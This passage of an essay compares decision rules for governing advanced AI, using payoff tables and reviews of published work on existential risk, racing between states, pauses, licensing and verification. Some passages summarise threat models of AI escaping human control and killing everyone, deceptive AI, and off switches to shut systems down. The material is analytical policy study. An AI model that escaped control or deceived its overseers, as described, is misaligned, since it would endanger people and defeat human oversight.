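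The cost of a rule can itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein's example is an American proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. On the lowest estimate that Sunstein cites, every $7 million spent on regulation leads to one death, so $200 million might lead to almost 30. Economists dispute such estimates, but a strong precautionary principle requires only that a harm be possible, so these deaths would count.

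The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection to precaution against any conceivable catastrophe. As Turner and Hartzell recount, he compared such precaution to Pascal's wager, which overlooks the possibility that God punishes people who believe only to avoid punishment. Similarly, any precaution might conceivably cause a catastrophe.

These objections defeat a rule that forbids every option with a possible catastrophe, but they don't defeat maximin. Maximin ranks options against each other, so at least one always ranks highest, as Licensing did when the disaster was added to the table. However, when every option's worst case is extinction, maximin permits them all, which gives a government no more guidance than a rule that forbids them all.

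Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The original table of Halt, Licensing and Open development has this defect. It lists the dangers of the technology but none of the dangers of doing without it, so Halt was bound to look safe.

Dividing the work among agencies can have the same effect. Hansson warned that caution in separate decisions may add up to a lack of caution overall. For example, one agency might ban research on dangerous viruses, a second might block a new kind of vaccine, and a third might forbid hospitals from sharing data with an AI system that detects outbreaks. Each agency would have removed the worst case it was responsible for, but together they might have left the country unable to stop a pandemic.

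### Which outcome is the worst

Maximin requires judging which outcome is worst, and for a technology as powerful as advanced AI, the worst outcome may not be extinction. Hansson notes that precaution is possible only if people can compare the outcomes well enough to make that judgement.

Bostrom recognises four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might go extinct. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, by which he means nearly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. It might reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects. Bostrom considers the last three about as serious as extinction, because each could destroy a similarly enormous amount of future value.

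This matters for Halt because one of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. If Halt were permanent and kept humanity from ever reaching maturity, it would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, and maxipok would reject it even if it saved everyone alive. Someone who thinks billions of people living decent lives is much better than extinction will want a narrower definition. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a recent critique of the rule, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. A permanent Halt worth 40 would not be an existential catastrophe under that definition.

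It is harder to say whether a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe, because life under it could be anything from wonderful to horrific, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that advanced AI could enforce a constitution or a ruler's wishes indefinitely, since it can copy itself, store backups and check that its goals have not changed.

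Suppose that enforcing Halt requires a world authority that might become a permanent dictatorship, and that the safety conditions under Licensing might fail. If the dictatorship would be better than extinction, maximin selects Halt. If it would be worse, maximin rejects Halt, because the worst outcome of the other two policies is extinction. Two officials who agree on every fact could therefore apply maximin and reach opposite conclusions about Halt because they disagree about whether the dictatorship would be worse than extinction.

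Some outcomes are worse than extinction on almost anyone's view. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings living long lives of excruciating pain. They think it at least fairly plausible that ten times as many such beings would be ten times as bad, and conclude that there is no limit to how bad the future could be.

If a future like that is possible under every policy that keeps humanity alive, maximin implies something much worse than Bostrom's party. A policy certain to end humanity painlessly would score 0 in every state. Halt, Licensing and Open development would each have a lowest payoff below 0, so maximin would select the policy that ends humanity, however small the chance of lasting torment. Minimax regret would too, if the torment were more than 100 points worse than extinction. A defender could reply that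 such futures are too far-fetched to list. That may be right, but anyone who lists extinction by AI and omits permanent suffering caused by AI has to explain why only the first has enough evidence to be included.

### A world government that makes the future worse

MacAskill and Assadi direct their main example against maxipok. In it, terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk that this will happen within the century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero. It would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without such a government is worth 100, the options compare as follows.

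| Option | Payoff if terrorists would fail (99%) | Payoff if they would succeed (1%) | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government | 95 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| No world government | 100 | 0 | 95 | 99 |

Maxipok favours the world government because it raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 100%. Maximin favours it because its worst outcome is 95 rather than 0, and minimax regret favours it because its largest possible regret is 5 rather than 95. Expected value would favour it only if the risk of extinction were above 5%, and here the risk is 1%. Buchak's risk-weighted rule, with the same squared probabilities as before, also favours having no world government, which scores about 98 against 95.

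The rules that accept the government differ in how much loss they would allow. Minimax regret would reject it if it reduced the value of the future by more than half. Maximin would allow a 99% loss to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Maxipok would allow any loss short of one drastic enough to be a catastrophe itself. It would also reject the government if there were, say, a 2% chance of it becoming a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction.

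MacAskill and Assadi generalise the example by splitting the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. With x for the action and b for the baseline, in which nobody takes it, the gain is

EVₓ − EV_b = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain or loss from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the total is −4. Maxipok includes only the first part.

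That would do little harm if the second part were always small. The assumption behind this, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, is that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can move it in between. Bostrom has written that the idea of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures divide in this way, and has suggested that many good enough civilisations will gradually approach the best possible course.

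MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they will. An immortal dictator might discover what is morally right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Rich people with sincere moral beliefs might spend their resources on endless temples. Different groups might settle different star systems, some using them well and others badly, so the value of the whole could lie anywhere between the extremes.

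Dichotomy would also hold if there were a fairly low limit on how good the future can be, since most futures without a catastrophe might then come close to it. For example, a future with a hundred billion free and happy people may seem nearly as good as possible. But the same view would also need a limit on how bad the future can be, and MacAskill and Assadi's example of mass suffering suggests there is none.

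Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything except extinction will eventually fade. Empires fall, and a world government might too. MacAskill and Assadi answer that AI could make institutions permanent, and that groups that settle distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. They think values, institutions or the distribution of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They would therefore widen the priority from existential risk to any event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

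The world government example refutes maxipok as a strict rule. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he never claimed was valid everywhere. Someone who stipulates that a policy would reduce all future value by 5% can reject it by simple arithmetic, but a real official would have to estimate that figure, probably with even less evidence than for the risk of a terrorist attack. Maxipok may still be the best guide when nobody can say how a policy would affect the distant future apart from the chance of surviving to see it. It is least reliable for policies that concentrate power, because their possible harm to the future is easy to foresee even if nobody can measure it.

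### Risk aversion and the length of the future

Maximin could recommend ending humanity because it judges each option only by its worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that a much milder aversion to risk can lead to the same recommendation. Longtermists usually use expected value to argue that ensuring a long and good future is among the most urgent priorities. Pettigrew keeps their view of which outcomes are good but replaces expected value with Buchak's rule.

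Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund would lower the probability of extinction within a century by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation would raise it by the same amount, painlessly. The donor considers four futures, which Pettigrew values by the total happiness they contain, measured in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
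|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The happy future is 100 times as probable as the miserable one, so the Happy Future Fund is the better choice under expected value, adding about a billion units. But suppose the donor's function is r(q) = q^1.5. Someone with this attitude values a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain, which is cautious but not extreme. The miserable future now gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. Keeping humanity alive makes both futures more probable, which Buchak's rule counts as a net loss. The rule therefore ranks the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last.

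The result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it depends on the other numbers. The ranking would reverse for this donor if the miserable future had a probability of one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, or if art, science and other achievements made the happy future about three times as valuable. Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule out either change. Pettigrew does not endorse the conclusion. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' values or their view that only consequences matter, but he remains agnostic.

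A donor who does not mind risk could ignore the argument, so Pettigrew adds another, about eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls, all of them will be badly hurt. She has no time to consult them but knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a person who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many future people will presumably be cautious too, so even a bold donor should perhaps choose on their behalf as a cautious one would.

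In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give a different explanation of why the leader of the climbers should turn back, which is that people should not expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Their explanation also allows a surgeon to perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid this.

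Consulting the attitudes of future people raises a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example, if a woman has a child in her turbulent twenties, the child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. Either choice goes against the attitudes of the child she has, because the cautious child would have wanted her to wait and the risk-loving child would have wanted her to take the gamble.

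Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew's calculation doesn't properly respect individual attitudes even when the population is fixed. Suppose two cautious people can each have a welfare of 5, or can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss guarantees a higher total, 11 instead of 10, so a rule that applies caution to the total approves it. Each person would refuse the toss, because if their caution is represented by squaring the probability of winning, the toss scores only 2.75, less than the certain 5. A rule that respected their attitudes would have to start from each person's own prospects, and Mogensen argues that no known rule of this kind gives acceptable results when different choices bring different people into existence.

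These replies weaken the case for making a bold donor act cautiously, but they don't apply to a donor who is already cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that donor by arguing that the best way to reduce the chance of a miserable future is usually to work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and the mistreatment of animals. If two actions reduce that chance equally, the one that makes mediocre and happy futures more probable is better than the one that makes extinction more probable, whatever one's attitude to risk.

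Hastening extinction might not reduce the chance of misery. Voluntary extinction is unlikely because people want children and everyone would have to comply. The more realistic means are war, runaway climate change or reckless work on advanced AI, and each could leave survivors in a worse world.

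## Delay, reversibility and competition between states

In the examples so far, a government chose a policy once, and no other government's choice affected the result. Real governments can halt a technology for a few years and then decide again, and their rivals may keep developing it in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that it can be better to delay a project that nobody can undo, such as building on a wilderness, if people will know more later. This can be true even when the project looks worthwhile on average today, because going ahead now gives up the chance to act on what they learn. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

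Suppose we divide the time the payoffs cover into two equal periods. Each period is worth 20 without the technology and 50 with a safe technology. A new policy, Wait, halts development in the first period while researchers find out whether the technology is safe. The government then permits or bans it.

| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
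| Halt for good | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Wait | 70 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Licensing | 80 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Open development | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Wait has the same worst case as a permanent halt, and its largest regret is half as large. It also dominates a permanent halt, although the two tie under maximin, which compares only their lowest payoffs. Licensing is still the best option under minimax regret. If the research took less than a third of the total time, Wait would be worth more than 80 in the safe state and would dominate Licensing too.

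If the technology is as likely to be dangerous as safe, Open development averages 50 and Wait averages 55. Without the research, a government that waited would do best to go ahead in the second period, which averages 45. The research therefore adds 10 to the value of waiting, enough to make Wait better than Open development.

The case for waiting depends on the mistake being permanent. Suppose a dangerous technology made only the first period worthless, and the government could then withdraw it. Open development would yield 100 or 20, an average of 60, and would beat waiting.

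Maximin's choice also depends on whether the research is reliable. If researchers might wrongly clear a dangerous technology, Wait could end in extinction after the first period, with a payoff of 20. Maximin would then require the permanent halt, however rare such errors were, just as it required Savage's climber to throw away a ladder he could have tested.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

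Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some of the sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back.

Nobody knows whether this disaster is coming, but each year without it is evidence that it isn't. Suppose people initially give it a 20% probability, and that if it is coming, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without it, they should put the probability at about 8%, and after 40 years at about 3%.

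A planner should let a sector switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up as people become more confident. In one illustration, the damage is one to five times a sector's output and half the sectors can't switch back. Full adoption then takes longer when the technology improves faster, about 40 years at 2.6% a year and almost 60 at 3.8%.

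In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses for sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefits. Their planner is indifferent to risk, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility, not from extra weight on the worst case.

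Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax would slow them down, but it couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* therefore also considers barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has proved fairly safe elsewhere.

In this model people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) questions that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He supposes that people discover harms only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

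For example, suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also causes a harm of 3 in each if the technology is harmful. A government that couldn't learn from the first period would allow it only if the probability of harm were below one in three. If full use in the first period would reveal the harm, and the government could then withdraw the technology, a trial would be worthwhile if that probability were below one in two.

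Gans compares how the chance to learn affects early adoption in four cases. An optimist here would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, possibly faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

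Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but they can miss how people change their behaviour. For instance, AI might make school assessment harder and demotivate students, but teach them better in the long run. A short trial might not show which effect was larger.

Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to, unlike extinction. Using weaker systems might reveal faults that would be fatal in stronger ones, but only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. If a government follows maximin and can learn about the technology only by using it, it will never learn anything, because the trial could have the worst outcome.

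### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that people also die while a government waits, about 170,000 a day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

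In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it would kill everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

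which is true for any x below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatments, that ageing remains incurable without superintelligence, and that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now. It treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

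Bostrom notes that x could also be read as the expected share of people who die. Under the model, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then be justified if the surviving 4% each gained 1,400 years, because the average would rise to 56 years. Most people would find that monstrous, which is a reason to doubt that average life expectancy captures what is at stake.

Maximin and minimax regret give opposite results in this model. Maximin rules out launching, because never launching guarantees an average of 40 more years of life, while a launch could leave people with none. Minimax regret favors launching, because each person would lose 1,360 years if a safe launch were refused and 40 if a launch proved fatal. This second result would reverse if the end of humanity were considered worse than the deaths themselves by at least 1,320 years of life for each person alive, and people who care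 about future generations may well see it that way.

Bostrom then considers postponing the launch. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a version of the model in which life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it, and people discount the future by 3% a year and are somewhat reluctant to gamble with their lifespans.

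| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | 4 days | 4.4 years | 46.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |

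Long waits are best only if the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting usually achieves little.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built the first system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He advises developers to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, they launch soon if the system keeps passing safety tests and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Waiting for test results again has option value, but developers must keep a potentially lethal system under control while they study it.

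He leaves future generations for later work and recommends no particular policy. He warns that nobody fully controls the timing, and that an attempted pause might drive research into secret or military programmes, let computing power accumulate so that progress jumps when the pause ends, or turn into a permanent ban. He adds that a cure for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would justify a much longer wait, and that the old and the ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

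### Whose lives and whose consent

The mathematician Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that these caveats give Bostrom deniability. Readers may conclude that humanity should hurry, but Bostrom can reply to critics that this follows from only one moral view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future people.

He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. Many people care about what happens after their deaths, and he expects most would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should not take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

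Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from readers online. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it may be part of a more complicated one, so its implications are worth working out. He accepted that the model omits some of people's preferences. He said that wanting one's children to live well favours a later launch, while wanting the same for one's parents favours an earlier one, and that a preference for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. On who should decide, he replied that a surgeon's patient makes the final choice but can still benefit from someone working out the trade-offs. He conceded that people might quote the paper misleadingly.

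These replies are a fair defence of studying the question, but they don't answer the objection about consent. A patient can avoid the risk of surgery by refusing it, but someone who refuses superintelligence would still be exposed to its risk. The 97% figure shows how much an extremely long life would be worth to someone who cared only about expected years. It is not an estimate of the risk that people would accept or that a government could impose on them.

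### When a rival may go ahead

If one government decides to wait, another may go ahead. Suppose two rival countries can each halt or race. If only one races and the technology is safe, the racing country gains a monopoly worth 100 and can dominate the other. The dominated country scores this outcome at −20, worse than extinction. If both race and the technology is safe, they share the benefits and each gets 60. A dangerous technology kills everyone if either country builds it.

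| This country's policy | Rival halts, safe | Rival halts, dangerous | Rival races, safe | Rival races, dangerous | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 40 | −20 | 0 | −20 | 80 |
| Race | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Maximin leads a single cautious government to halt, but two governments that each follow it on their own will race, because each ranks the worst result of halting, the rival's monopoly, below the worst result of racing, extinction. Minimax regret also leads both to race. Yet if both halted, each would be sure of a payoff of 40, while if both race, each might get 0.

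This result depends on ranking a rival's monopoly below extinction. Most people would probably prefer living under a foreign power to dying, and might score it at 10. Maximin would then rank halting and racing equally, because both have a lowest payoff of 0: a country that halts can still die from its rival's technology. Even under the original ranking, the two policies tie if a country could race and still lose, since either could then leave it under its rival's control.

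Tan (2025) finds a similar problem in *The Suicide Region*, which models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can). Option value normally gives investors a reason to delay when they are very uncertain. In Tan's model, that reason disappears because the loser of the race also suffers from any disaster the winner causes.

Let V be the value of a successful launch, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each country if it isn't, and I the cost of launching. If the winner takes everything, the average payoffs are

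launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect which is better. A country should launch first whenever πV > I.

Suppose V is 100, π is 50%, D is 200 and I is 10. Launching first is then worth −60 and letting the rival launch is worth −100, so each country wants to go first, although both would get 0 if neither launched. If the disaster were ten times worse, going first would still be better by 40, so even a frightening accident might fail to stop the race.

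Fear of an AI disaster might speed up the race if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. A government that thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe, and its rival's only 50%, has an expected gain of 70 from going first. If the disaster would be ten times worse, the expected gain rises to 250.

Tan compares only launching now with having the rival launch now, at the same level of safety. If the rival held back, a country might test for longer, which would lower the risk for both. The model also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If both countries were guaranteed equal shares of the benefits, launching first would bring only the cost of launching, so neither would have a reason to rush.

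Bostrom mentions a more modest kind of restraint, in which a developer that is ahead pauses to spend its lead on safety work and resumes when a competitor catches up. This needs no treaty, but at the start of 2026 he thought the leading developers were only a few months ahead of their rivals.

### What verification would change

An agreement to halt removes the incentive to race only if each country can check that the other is complying. If inspectors would detect any cheating soon enough for the other country to catch up, neither country could win a monopoly by breaking the agreement, because its rival would join the race. The only possible outcomes would be that both halt or both race.

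| Joint outcome | Payoff to each if safe | Payoff to each if dangerous | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Both race | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Both rules now favour the halt because halting no longer exposes either country to a monopoly held by the other. Neither country has become more trusting or more afraid of the technology.

Speed of detection matters as much as accuracy. If inspectors discovered a secret project only after it had an unbeatable lead, the country that had kept to the agreement would still face a payoff of −20. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to pause large training runs temporarily, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. He warns that some parties might run covert programmes, and that strict worldwide enforcement could itself lead towards totalitarianism.

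Tan expects monitoring to help most while both countries are far from success. A leader that knows its rival can't launch for years has time to make its system safe. Near the end, the same information could be dangerous, because a country that saw its rival about to win might launch an unsafe system first to avoid being dominated.

No inspection system is perfect, and under maximin it doesn't matter how unlikely undetected cheating is. Halting could leave the rival with a monopoly, so a government that considers this worse than extinction will race. A government that weighs the outcomes by probability can accept some risk of being cheated. If the technology is as likely to be safe as dangerous, racing averages 30, since the rival will either match it or already be racing in secret. Halting averages 40 with an honest rival and −10 with one that cheats undetected. Halting is therefore better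 if the chance of undetected cheating is below 20%. Under maximin, the agreement can survive only if officials decide that such cheating is too far-fetched to include among the possible outcomes.

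## What each rule recommends for governing advanced AI

Few people who propose or write AI policies say which decision rule they follow. One can still ask which rule would select their policy, given the outcomes they think possible, but the answer is an interpretation they might not accept.

### An international halt with an off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describe how a verified halt might work in two steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They could then use it for a "Halt", a global moratorium on the most advanced systems that might last for decades. Barnett and Scher saw too little political will for a halt in 2025, so they mainly ask governments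 to build the switch and keep the option open.

They want to avoid four outcomes. The first is that AI escapes human control and probably kills everyone, which they consider the default result of building superintelligence soon. The others are that people misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons, that great powers fight a war over it, and that a harmful order such as a global dictatorship becomes permanent. They rate the halt and three other scenarios on each risk.

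| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI development elsewhere. Light-Touch leaves development to private companies. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

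The halt rates at least as well as each alternative on every risk, and better on at least two, so someone who cared only about the four risks could choose it without a decision rule. The dispute is about what the ratings leave out. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would delay AI's benefits, be difficult to implement and not be a complete strategy. Their "low" ratings also apply only to a halt that works. If some countries evaded it, the others could face the danger of a rival's monopoly.

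Maximin supports Barnett and Scher's proposal only if a halt rules out extinction, and a low risk of extinction doesn't meet that condition. If extinction remains possible in all four scenarios and is the worst possible outcome in each, maximin ranks them equally. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction might use maximin to reject the halt. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a government could abuse an off switch, though they think careful design and enforcement by many countries would reduce that danger.

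Barnett and Scher's reasoning is closer to maxipok, or to a limit on acceptable risk. They write that nobody should build systems that could cause extinction without "justified confidence in a positive outcome". Expected value leads to the same policy if you share their beliefs. Suppose extinction scores −950, as before, and the safety conditions under Licensing fail in half of dangerous cases. Halt then has the highest expected value once the probability of danger passes about 7%, compared with 27% if the conditions fail in one in ten. Barnett and Scher think researchers may need decades to learn how to shape an advanced system's goals, so they would presumably expect safety conditions imposed today to fail often.

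The off switch has broader appeal than the halt because governments can build it without agreeing on how large the risk is. Suppose Open development has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and in half of those cases the switch would stop the system in time, leaving the world with Halt's payoff of 40. The switch then raises the expected value of Open development from −5 to about 45, before subtracting the cost of the switch. Maximin gives the government no reason to build the switch, because it might fail and so leaves the worst case unchanged.

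In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used to train a model, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations easier to hide. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

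That last provision makes a halt easier to defend under minimax regret, because a world that keeps today's AI loses less than a world without any. In the original example, the rule switches from Licensing to Halt if Halt's payoff rises from 40 to above 65. A moratorium that ended when researchers had solved the safety problems would lose even less, just as Wait lost less than a permanent halt.

### Licences and risk thresholds

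Supporters of licensing want developers to go ahead only after showing that a system is safe enough. In their article, Tokson, Arbel and Lin favour a government licence. Staged deployment is a weaker version in which a developer gives a system to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Both approaches require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests where to put such thresholds for eight kinds of risk. These include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously or deceives people, but also toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption. Raman and colleagues want companies and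 governments to prevent intolerable harm instead of repairing it afterwards. Since nobody has good data on models that don't exist yet, they advise aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds.

This proposal resembles the students' preference for an income floor, with a maximum acceptable risk in place of the minimum income. A developer must stay within the limit for each kind of risk and may otherwise pursue the benefits. The proposal differs from maximin, which would ignore discrimination as long as extinction was possible. Raman and colleagues don't present it as an application of any rule discussed here, and a regulator could also derive the limits from expected value.

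If "good, not perfect" means that the thresholds sometimes miss a lethal system, minimax regret can recommend Halt instead of Licensing. Expected value can still favour Licensing if such misses are rare enough.

The timing of the tests matters as much as their accuracy. A licence to sell a model protects the public if the danger comes from customers who misuse the model. But if a model could escape its developers' control during training, the licence would have to cover training too.

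### Resilience without restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and they set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations needed time to adapt. They expect people to keep control of AI during a similarly gradual change. They take accidents, misuse, arms races, inequality and concentrated power seriously, but regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as by far the most speculative danger.

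Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want society to become better at absorbing and repairing harm. For example, email providers can catch phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, so a government need not stop AI models from writing persuasive emails. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose confining powerful models to a few trusted companies. They think this would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure, because many people would depend on the same few systems.

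Their argument depends on whether people could recover. Suppose resilience raises Open development's payoff in the dangerous state from 0 to 50, because people can repair the harm even though it is serious. Open development would then dominate both Halt and Licensing, so every sensible rule would select it. If its payoff rose only to 35, maximin would select Halt again, but minimax regret would still select Open development because its payoff would be at most 5 below the best policy's.

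Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating a decision rule when they prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. This is much like robust decision making. Better vaccines and computer security easily meet this standard, but their opposition to restricting AI is harder to justify by it. If they are wrong about superintelligence, an unrestricted developer might build a system that causes human extinction. They could rightly reply that restrictions also do harm if the opposite assumption is false, but that harm would be easier to reverse than extinction.

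Barnett and Scher make a related objection to "defensive acceleration", a proposal to invest heavily in technologies that favour defenders over attackers. They think making a biological weapon is much easier than defending against one. Rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't settle the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how quickly people will rely on AI and give up control over it.

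### Open competition with light rules

Barnett and Scher are critics of light regulation, and the Light-Touch row in their table reflects their view. Supporters usually fear a different outcome, that their country will fall behind. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance in AI and predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The administration wanted to remove regulations that slow companies down, but it also planned to test advanced models for national security risks and to require screening of synthetic DNA orders in federally funded research.

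In March 2026 the administration released another policy framework. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article in The Progressive that opposes the framework, quotes its aims of "accelerating deployment" across the economy and overriding state AI laws.

Expected value supports open competition if catastrophe is improbable enough. In the earlier example, with extinction valued at −950, the probability had to be below about 2%. Minimax regret supports open competition if the benefits forgone under regulation would exceed the largest loss that regulation could prevent, which is easier to believe if extinction is not among the outcomes considered. Maximin can support it if a rival's victory would be worse than extinction and racing would prevent that victory. Probably few of the policy's supporters would make that claim, but more could argue that American restraint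 wouldn't lower the risk because China would build the same systems anyway.

The table gives the assumption on which each proposal depends most, and the rules that support it if the assumption is true.

| Proposal | Decisive assumption | Supporting rule |
|---|---|---|
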